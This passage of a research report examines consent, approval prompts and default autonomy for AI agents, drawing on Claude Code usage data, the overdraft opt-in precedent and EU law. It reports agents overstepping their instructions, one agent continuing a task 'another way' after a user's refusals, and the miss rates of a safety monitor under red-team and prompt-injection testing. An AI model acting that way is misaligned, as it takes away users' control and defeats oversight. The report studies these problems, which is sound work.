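- Each service that could still act for her puts up a "fence", after which it refuses anything that depends on the old grant.
- Each service reports what it accepted before the fence and what it passed to others. The system matches every item sent with an item received, so that no job is lost between two services that both report having nothing left to do.
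- A shared helper may continue only after it has switched, on the record, to a permission that doesn't depend on hers.

The system then reports that the old authority has ended, that it is still active somewhere, or that its status is unknown. If a service doesn't reply, the status is reported as unknown, however long the user waits. This is less reassuring than a message reading "access removed", but the user can see when she needs to call the bank.

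In Zhu and Wang's tests, a job that the agent had already scheduled got through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that only retired the grant. Two runs that added fences blocked it, as did one with a restart and one with an outdated process. All 17 test cases gave the expected result. However, the method depends on the cooperation of outside providers, and the tests involved none. If a payment service offers no fence, no expiry and no way to ask what it is doing, the answer remains unknown. The method also does not reverse a payment that a service accepted before its fence was in place.

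In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) applies a similar check when the agent acts. Every approval carries the version number of the authority behind it. If an agent queues a trade under version 41 and its authority then shrinks, creating version 42, a final check blocks the trade before it reaches the market. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

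A simpler remedy is to make permissions expire quickly. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and a sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour. Under a 90-day grant, the agent could be required to renew its credential every hour, and the system would stop renewing it once she revoked the grant. That would limit most of the damage to an hour, though it would not stop the 45-euro payment that the payment service had already agreed to send.

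### Autonomy certificates

Mandates and credentials describe what a user allowed, but not whether the agent is fit to have that freedom or will stop and ask when it should. Feng and colleagues propose a separate document for this, the autonomy certificate. It would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and setting. Other developers and agents could read it before dealing with the agent.

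To obtain a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The case would follow the format of the safety cases that engineers write for hazardous systems, with objectives, arguments, evidence and a statement of where the argument applies. An independent body, which Feng and colleagues suggest could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would then run its own private tests. If the agent failed, the developer could revise the agent or the case and try again.

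For the bill-payer, a level 4 case might include the claim that the agent always asks for approval of any payment over 200 euros. A tester could plant a bill for 201 euros, an urgent one for 5,000, and one with a note that the customer has already approved it. Keeping the tests private makes it harder for a developer to prepare the agent for those particular bills.

A certificate would lapse when the agent or its surroundings changed. Feng and colleagues' examples are a new tool that can alter a database and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would have to apply again, though minor updates could go through faster. Developers change prompts and models often, so the scheme would depend heavily on who decides what counts as minor.

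To decide which level to apply for, the developer can use Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, adding help from a user until the agent succeeds. Suppose the evaluator sets a pass mark of 95% of bills handled correctly:

| Round | Help from the standby user | Bills handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (level 5) | 82% |
| 2 | Approves or rejects (level 4) | 91% |
| 3 | Also answers questions about preferences (level 3) | 96% |

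These invented results would put the agent at level 3. The standby user may be a person or another AI agent, and the evaluator determines the level from logs of what that user did. Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level it expects and moving up or down from there.

With a pass mark of 90%, the same agent would reach level 4, and with 80% it would reach level 5. Whoever sets the pass mark therefore largely decides how much freedom the agent gets. A family might accept more errors on a phone bill than on the rent.

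The test partly measures capability, so it can't confirm the certificate's terms on when the agent will consult the user. An agent that paid 99% of bills correctly by itself would score level 5 even if its developer had built it to consult the user every time. To support a lower ceiling, testers would have to look for cases where the agent acted when it should have asked, as with the planted bills.

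### The lower of two limits

Because a certificate sets a maximum, it leaves the user free to choose less. If C is the certified level and U is the level she chooses, the agent should run at

L = min(C, U)

An agent's certificate limits its autonomy, and the user can choose any level up to that limit. If the certificate is for level 4, she can choose level 3 and have the agent consult her. If she chooses level 5, she gets level 4, and the agent still needs her approval for consequential payments. If a law required certificates, the limit would be a default restriction, and her choice of level within it would be an opt-in scheme.

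Real permissions have more than one dimension, as Shajari points out, so sometimes neither limit is lower overall. Suppose that tests support payments of up to 150 euros to any utility company, while the user's grant allows 200 euros but names only four companies. The agent should then follow the stricter limit on each dimension, paying at most 150 euros and only to those four companies. Shajari would also reduce an agent's authority when the conditions it was tested under no longer hold. New evidence could restore that authority, but never beyond what the user allowed.

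The limits of a person's consent are enforced only if software refuses actions that exceed them. For example, a certificate in an agent's files that records those limits has no effect at a bank that never reads it.

### What is in use?

*Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live purchases by agents in July, and that Meta called shopping the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200. But merchants, card issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026).

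| Scheme | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth tokens, with cancellation | In everyday use |
| AP2 v0.2 | Published with sample code; standards work continues at FIDO |
| EMVCo's framework for card payments by agents | Draft, out for comment |
| EU wallet attestations of an agent's authority | Legal basis in place; gradual rollout |
| Common credential formats at the IETF | Drafts |
| Zhu and Wang's and Shajari's checks | Prototypes that passed their authors' own tests |
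| Autonomy certificates and assisted evaluation | On paper only |

The schemes closest to practical use all concern payments, where a card issuer can already refuse a transaction and somebody has to absorb the loss. An agent that sends emails or edits files has no equivalent of the card issuer, and the people who receive its messages have little they can check to confirm what the user consented to.

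### What a signature cannot prove

Even a flawless mandate shows only that a person agreed to certain terms. The cryptographic record would look the same if she had mistakenly thought that the 600-euro cap covered the whole 90 days, or if she had signed because her landlord accepts rent only through an agent.

Rida notes that under European law, mistake, fraud and duress can still invalidate signed consent when an agent is involved. Duress includes the abuse of someone's dependence. A mistake might come from the agent's own bad recommendation, and dependence might arise where people can reach a service only by using the assistant. The EU's Digital Services Act separately bans deceptive interfaces that seriously impair a user's free and informed choice. But a court considers these questions only after the payment, and only if somebody complains. The merchant's software has a second or two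 to decide whether to accept the payment, and it can check the signature and the limits but not what the user understood.

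## Do people understand what they approve?

Doctors and medical researchers follow a demanding standard for permission called informed consent. They must tell the patient what she is agreeing to (disclosure), and she must grasp it (understanding), decide without pressure (voluntariness), and be capable of making the decision (competence). *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on consent to social robots, stresses understanding because people often assume that anyone who has the information has understood it.

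The case for opt-in autonomy depends on the user having accepted the risk, and she can't accept a risk she doesn't know about. Approving a 20-euro internet bill hardly calls for the medical standard, but the more damage an agent could do, the closer her approval should come to it.

### Approval prompts and the four conditions

Many approval prompts give users too little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some that read "Allow this action?" with no context, and most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even a complete command can reveal very little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Prompts that showed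 commands but not their effects played a part in 31 of the incidents.

People who approve permissions one at a time may also miss what those permissions allow in combination. In an example from ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?*, a company lets an agent read its customer records and, separately, write to a marketing platform. Nobody has agreed to let the agent move customers' data from one to the other.

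A longer notice may not help people understand what they approve. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends a spoken notice or a standard sentence in the patient's language over a long technical form, which discloses "in name only". For the bill-payer, "Send 180 euros to the electricity company now; you can't reverse this" would be enough.

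Understanding is harder to judge from outside, and people may misjudge their own. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a later survey of 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Almost half of the interviewees said they had only a partial understanding or none. They were confident about what they could see, such as changed files, but much less confident about how the agent made decisions or used their data.

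Nobody forces users to click "approve", but turning on automatic approval doesn't show that they thought the risk worth taking. Automatic approval figured in 80 of the 290 incident reports, and the users who had switched it on were trying to avoid the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session.

An adult who runs her own finances is competent to let software pay her bills, but she may be unable to evaluate a database command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends giving oversight to people with the expertise to assess an agent's output, which a company can arrange but a household usually can't.

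### The 1,053-tester experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of whether people notice a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

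The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
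|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught little that the software check missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Stopping every command that either the check blocked or a tester refused would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people see so many requests that they stop paying attention. Studies of phone permissions and browser warnings found the same inattention years ago, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points to cookie banners, which web users learned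 to click away. But fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and less sense of which commands belonged there. A developer protecting her own company's database might check more carefully. However, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so some of the decline could reflect differences between people with long and short sessions.

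The experiment also reports no false-alarm rate, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, partly fills that gap. An earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, an instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

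The main limitation is that the comparison measures the check against how people typically approve actions, not against someone who reads every command and knows the system. In March Anthropic conceded that for users who approve each action carefully, switching to the check is "arguably a regression", and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

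Some evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, these were not random samples, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, since it published the figures when it made the automated check the default. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

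### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions, according to the August article. Anthropic had put the figure at 93% in March. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. The experiment is more informative because the right answer was known.

Independent studies have found more mixed results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who were asked to approve each action refused about 60% of those that went beyond the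 goals.

That is far better than 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and there were only 18 of them. Both probably helped, though Yan didn't vary either. The tasks also differ, because people may welcome an action they didn't request. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have understood that action and welcomed it. This explanation seems less likely for the 12 who let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

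Another group in the same study first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When unrequested actions then came up for approval, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who had written no rules. Overall, the design with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Yan can't say why, since the 67% covers only actions that people had chosen to be asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already made the important decisions. Participants in every group reported high control, so users' feeling of control is poor evidence that they have it.

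Developers' own accounts suggest that they pay more attention to some permission requests than others. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided that dangerous requests look different from the others.

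A refusal can be as unclear as an approval. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. Someone who says no to one command may mean "not that way" or "don't do this at all", but most prompts offer a single button for both.

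The best evidence on change over months comes from code review, where developers decide whether to accept an agent's finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. From the early half of each reviewer's record to the late half, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote about 22% fewer comments by the end. Approval rates for human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply growing more lenient.

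The agents may have improved, which would justify the rise in approvals. Yu and colleagues think habituation is a better explanation, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), another study of how people oversee agents, cautions that someone who does little on screen may still be thinking hard.

### Is consent to a plan better informed?

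Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of single actions. Plans get more attention. They are written in ordinary language before any work has started, and they show what the agent is trying to achieve.

But rejecting a plan differs from refusing a command, which holds up work in progress. Rejecting a plan causes little disruption and may only be a request to do the tests first. Anthropic doesn't report the reasons for the rejections, and a high rate doesn't show that people reject the right plans.

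*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this more directly with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. The agent drafted a plan for each task, and three of the six plans contained flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plan, and about half could step in while the agent carried it out.

He et al. scored how well people's trust in a plan matched its quality, where 1 is a perfect match. Group averages ran from 0.75 to 0.97 for sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 for flawed ones. Most people trusted the plan either way, and being able to edit it didn't improve their judgement. In one task, a single step of the plan contained two transactions and the agent made only one of them. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% did when they could edit it. People who edited sound plans tended to make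 them worse, and reported more mental effort and frustration.

The study's agents were weaker than today's. Its flawed plans all belonged to the high-risk tasks, so it can't separate the effect of a bad plan from that of a difficult task. Still, it is the closest thing to a test of informed consent to plans, and the result was negative. Users engage with a plan more than with a command, but they seem to approve a plausible plan whether or not it is right. For example, a household that approves the month's bills as a list would probably notice a charge from a plumber it never hired, but might well miss that one line covers two payments.

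### Attempts to improve understanding

Explanations only sometimes help people understand what they approve. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that explanations helped people judge AI plans more accurately. Letting the model refine its plan showed signs of raising people's trust without improving their judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced misplaced reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A prompt should therefore put the evidence where the user can check it quickly, such as by showing the water company's invoice beside the payment.

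A stronger measure is to make people think before they can proceed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a comprehension check in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

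People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only against the what-if group, not against the group that answered no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with lower odds of a correct judgement than no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Such questions have worked in some simpler decisions, but this experiment gives little reason to require them before people approve every plan.

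Watching an agent work doesn't reliably show people what it is doing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents through a split screen, with the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight of them said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

Other ideas remain proposals. Yan suggests showing users examples of the prompts that an "ask" rule would produce, and giving reversible actions a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The countdown would save clicks, but silence would count as agreement, so a user who had left the room would approve every such action. Salerno and colleagues propose that each prompt state whether and how the action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't.

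Asking less often would also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a budget: a reviewer who gets five requests can read each one, but one who gets three hundred will approve the malicious one. The remaining prompts would also have to be clearer, since Anthropic's testers caught so little even at the start of a session. Security is another reason to limit prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. An attacker who can make the agent ask as often as he likes can tire the user before the harmful request arrives.

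## How much autonomy do people grant, and who sets the default?

People who tire of approval prompts can also switch them off. Until August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before most actions unless users changed a setting, so its usage records from before then show how much freedom people gave an agent when they had to opt in.

### What Claude Code users chose

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this gradual rise as a steady build-up of trust.

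There are other explanations. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between mid-September and the study's publication in February had run about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so some newcomers may just have taken a while to find the setting they preferred.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but only 32% of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed.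 Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks.

The study also covers 998,481 actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so the jobs that are hardest to check get less supervision. An AI model classified the actions and mislabeled some as having human involvement, so the true rate of involvement is probably lower.

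Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, 99.9% of turns lasted less than about 42 minutes.

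The two durations measure different things, as noted in the study. METR's figure is the time a human would need for tasks the model completes successfully half the time, and the agent may finish them much faster. Few people would let an agent pay their bills unsupervised if it got half of them wrong. Whether there is an overhang depends on what error rate people should accept, which usage data can't determine.

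By June 2026, many users had gone well beyond occasional auto-approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting it run certain shell commands without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

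The rules were often much broader than they looked. A rule that lets the agent run any Python code permits nearly everything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic gives a figure of 43% for rules of this kind and another 5% for rules that allow any shell command, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. Many users with such rules had probably granted more autonomy than they realised.

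### How an opt-in became the default

Claude Code has several permission modes, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents. The main ones are:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Little beyond reading files |
| Accept edits | Change files in the project folder and run common file commands |
| Plan | Research and propose changes, but edit nothing until the user approves a plan |
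| Auto | Whatever an automated check lets through |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and tries to block any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the program goes back to manual approval.

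Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as an optional preview. It described the existing manual default as "purposefully conservative" and safe, but too disruptive for anyone who wanted to start a large task and walk away. Auto mode became available to all users on 10 July and the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Business customers on the Enterprise plan or the big cloud platforms kept the manual default a little longer so that their administrators could review the change. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, except at organisations that have applied the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, where they still start in manual mode.

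Jeroen Vonk had chosen auto mode for himself in June, but he saw the August change as a different matter. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) observed that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

Making auto mode the default mostly affected users who had not set a different one. Those who had set one kept it, including any who had chosen to bypass every check, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Yet the case for auto mode is strongest for people who run agents with no checks at all. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was meant for them, and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the trouble. The new default left most of these users' settings unchanged and gave more autonomy to agents whose users had been approving each action.

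Anthropic's main answer is that most of those users weren't really checking. It cites the 97% approval rate and the experiment in which the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. It also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check for two weeks and suggested improvements. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the check missed then fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were synthetic and deliberately hard, so the check may miss a smaller share of problems in ordinary use.

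Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the check helps, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permissions bypassed, the average success rate was 0.09%.

The other reason is productivity. Anthropic reports that in organisations that adopted auto mode, developers who used it submitted about 25% more code changes for review. But keen or busy developers may have been the first to switch it on, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

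Anthropic also makes more money when agents run for longer, since it sells the models they run on. According to the announcement, auto mode makes models such as Claude Opus 5 "more practical to leave running for hours". The company therefore had a commercial reason to prefer a default that lets agents run for longer, although an agent that wiped a customer's database would be bad for business. This incentive doesn't make the safety evidence wrong. People who have never thought about the setting are also unlikely to have read the company's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves.

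The new default, auto mode, also nudges the agent to keep working without asking for clarification, according to Anthropic. Users therefore lose some of the open questions that Feng and colleagues place at level 3, as well as the yes-or-no prompts of level 4. In February, Anthropic had called the agent's own questions an important kind of oversight and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

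In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans. The company had by then merged its general-purpose agent into its chat assistant, and *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* promised users that "you keep the final say". The published safety figures, however, come only from Claude Code. In a February study, Anthropic had warned that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test code and compare versions before releasing it. An email sent to the wrong person cannot be taken back. The company says it used what it learned from the coding tests to strengthen the check in all its products, but only separate tests would show how well the check works on messages or purchases.

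Other large vendors face the same decision. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode, which uses a reviewing model, and a Full Access mode. These resemble Claude Code's auto and bypass modes. In the Trajectory Labs tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards, which could change the result. Microsoft and Google host Claude Code for business customers on their clouds, and interactive sessions there now also start in auto mode if the customer uses a supported model.

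Both OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have likewise argued that models can already do more than people ask of them, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A vendor that believes this will tend to think a cautious default leaves its product underused.

### Why defaults stick

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from American retirement plans. Most employers used to require staff to sign up. Some then began enrolling new staff automatically and letting them opt out, and in one study over 85% participated in the plan, nearly double the earlier rate. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013), a law review article, sorts the reasons people stay with a default into three kinds.

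Changing a default takes effort, and people may not know they can. People also tend to keep it because they put off decisions, dislike losing what they already have, and regret a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act. Some may take the default as advice, assuming that whoever set it knew best. This last reason could matter a great deal for AI agents, because a new user who can't judge how risky a command is may reasonably conclude that the maker would have left approval prompts on if they were needed.

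Regulators hope to use the same forces to protect people. If a law required every agent to ask before acting unless the user opted in to more autonomy, we might expect most users to keep the cautious setting. The United States tried a very similar approach with bank accounts, and it went badly for the customers it was most meant to help.

### The overdraft precedent

Since 2010, US banks may not charge a customer for overdrawing at a cash machine or with a one-off debit card purchase unless she has agreed to overdraft cover. If she hasn't agreed, the bank declines the card at no charge. She must agree by a positive act, such as ticking a box, after receiving a separate notice of the fees. The bank must also give her the same account terms whether or not she agrees.

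Regulators stepped in because overdraft fees were so high. In 2006 the median overdrawn debit purchase was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid within a week, the fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. The 14% of customers who overdrew five or more times a year were disproportionately poor and paid over 90% of the fees. Regulators cited the retirement research and expected most people to stay with the default.

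At first, most bank customers kept the default of no overdraft cover. By the end of 2010, customers at the large banks in one official study had accepted cover on only 15% of accounts. But acceptance was highest among the customers the opt-in rule was supposed to protect. At one large bank, Willis reports, 53% of customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year signed up within months, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of all new accounts.

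Surveys from the time suggest that frequent overdrafters didn't simply value the cover more. More than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year would rather have had a purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. Sixty percent of those who remembered signing up said they did it partly to avoid a charge for declined cards, but there was no such charge. Over half of those who had paid an overdraft fee didn't believe they had agreed to the cover.

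Banks had worked hard to get customers to agree to overdraft cover. They phoned frequent overdrafters at home, stationed staff at cash machines and showed online customers a question about overdraft cover before the banking page. They also made new customers tick yes or no, so they couldn't keep the default by doing nothing. In one survey, almost half of those who had signed up did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

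Willis argues that a protective default will fail when a strongly motivated firm opposes it, the firm can reach customers as they decide, the decision is confusing, and customers don't have settled preferences. She doesn't claim that everyone who accepted the cover was worse off, and people with no other cash in an emergency may have been glad of it.

Credit cards are a useful comparison. A 2009 law required card companies to get customers' consent before charging fees for going over the credit limit, and separate rules restricted the size of those fees. Most card companies decided that persuading customers to consent wasn't worth the cost. The consent requirement held because companies could make less money by getting around it.

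### Would an opt-in rule for agents hold?

The makers of AI agents have even better access to their customers than banks did, because they design every screen. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command in manual mode, it usually offers "Yes, and switch to auto mode" as one of the answers. Switching back for the current session takes one keystroke, but a terminal user who wants every session to start in manual mode has to edit a settings file, where manual mode is called "default" although it is no longer the default.

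The same design would undermine a legal requirement to start with approval prompts. Suppose that the household's bill-paying agent must ask before each payment, and each prompt includes a button to stop asking. With four bills a month, the user sees the button 48 times a year. If there is a 2% chance that she presses it on any one occasion, the chance that she has done so by the end of the year is

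1 − 0.98^48 ≈ 62%

If a user refuses to let a bill-paying app act without her approval, it can ask again at the next bill, but if she agrees once, the permission lasts until she looks for the setting to revoke it. An opt-in rule would therefore have to cover how often and when the maker may ask. Willis discusses a stronger measure, requiring people to spend some time with the default before they can leave it. For the bill-paying app, that might mean the user approves each payment for three months before the app may offer to pay without asking. She would learn how often the agent makes mistakes, though she might also get into the habit of approving payments without reading them.

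Users' preferences about agents also seem unsettled. When Yan's participants wrote standing rules, they mostly chose to be asked first, but then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. A maker could cite the first finding to support cautious defaults, or the second to argue that they are unnecessary.

The precedent fits less well on motive. A bank earned money directly from the customer's mistake, whereas the maker of a coding agent earns nothing when the agent deletes the wrong folder and may lose the customer. The maker benefits from longer runs and fewer interruptions, so it has good reason to prevent disasters but less reason to care about small errors that users never trace to the agent. A shopping agent's maker that took a commission on each purchase would have a motive much closer to the bank's.

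Willis doubts that regulators can control all the ways firms present a choice, partly because the US Constitution protects commercial speech. She concludes that where firms are motivated to move people out of a protective default, the default is unlikely to work without rules on the product itself. For the bill-payer, such a rule might cap what any agent can spend in a day, whatever its user has agreed to.

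### When the employer chooses

At work, someone other than the agent's user often sets the default. An administrator can choose the starting mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off entirely. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

For most purposes, the employer seems the right party to decide how much autonomy agents get. It owns the code and databases, pays for the damage, and can hire people who understand the risks. It can also stop staff from giving agents more freedom than is wise. Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether.

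Anthropic says the check has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. The figure alone doesn't show this, because the blocked actions could have been dangerous, harmless or a mix of both. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate of the check's earlier version, a session with 25 harmless actions has a chance of 1 − 0.996^25, or nearly 10%, of at least one false alarm. An employer that wants to know whether its default is protecting anyone would have to look at a sample of the blocked actions.

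An employer can't accept every risk on its staff's behalf. If an agent deletes a customer's records during an engineer's session, the company bears the loss, but the engineer may get the blame for a setting she didn't choose. Claude Code lets her switch a running session to manual approval. But if her colleagues submit 25% more changes in auto mode and her manager counts them, her careful review will look like slow work. An employer that wants engineers to be able to use manual approval in practice would have to tell them which tasks call for it, allow time for it, and record who chose the setting.

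The timing of the August change shows that Anthropic expected administrators at large companies, rather than individual subscribers, to make a considered decision. Administrators got extra weeks to review the change, and Anthropic promised to notify them before their default changed. Individual subscribers had a week between the announcement and the switch, and a notice in the product when their sessions began starting in auto mode.

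## Which laws restrict autonomous agents by default, and when can consent lift the restriction?

In most of the cases so far, a company chose the default and its customers could change it, but some laws also set defaults. Depending on the law, the affected person's consent to the risk may lift the restriction, have no effect, or lift it only if a regulator also agrees.

Most of these laws don't apply to the household's bill-paying agent, because its decisions are small and mainly concern the person who set it up. But suppose the electricity company also has an agent, which reads payment records and decides, with no employee involved, which customers must pay a 300-euro deposit or lose their supply. Those customers never chose the company's agent, and they could lose much more from its mistakes than from their own agents' mistakes.

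### Europe's ban on decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Cutting off a family's electricity would surely count too, but paying their 180-euro bill would not.

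Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions, is worded as a right but works as a ban. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a company can break the rule even if nobody has objected. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay loans, and banks used the scores to decide whether to lend. The court held that when a bank draws strongly on such a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. The same reasoning would seem to apply to an agent that rates customers for another company's agent.

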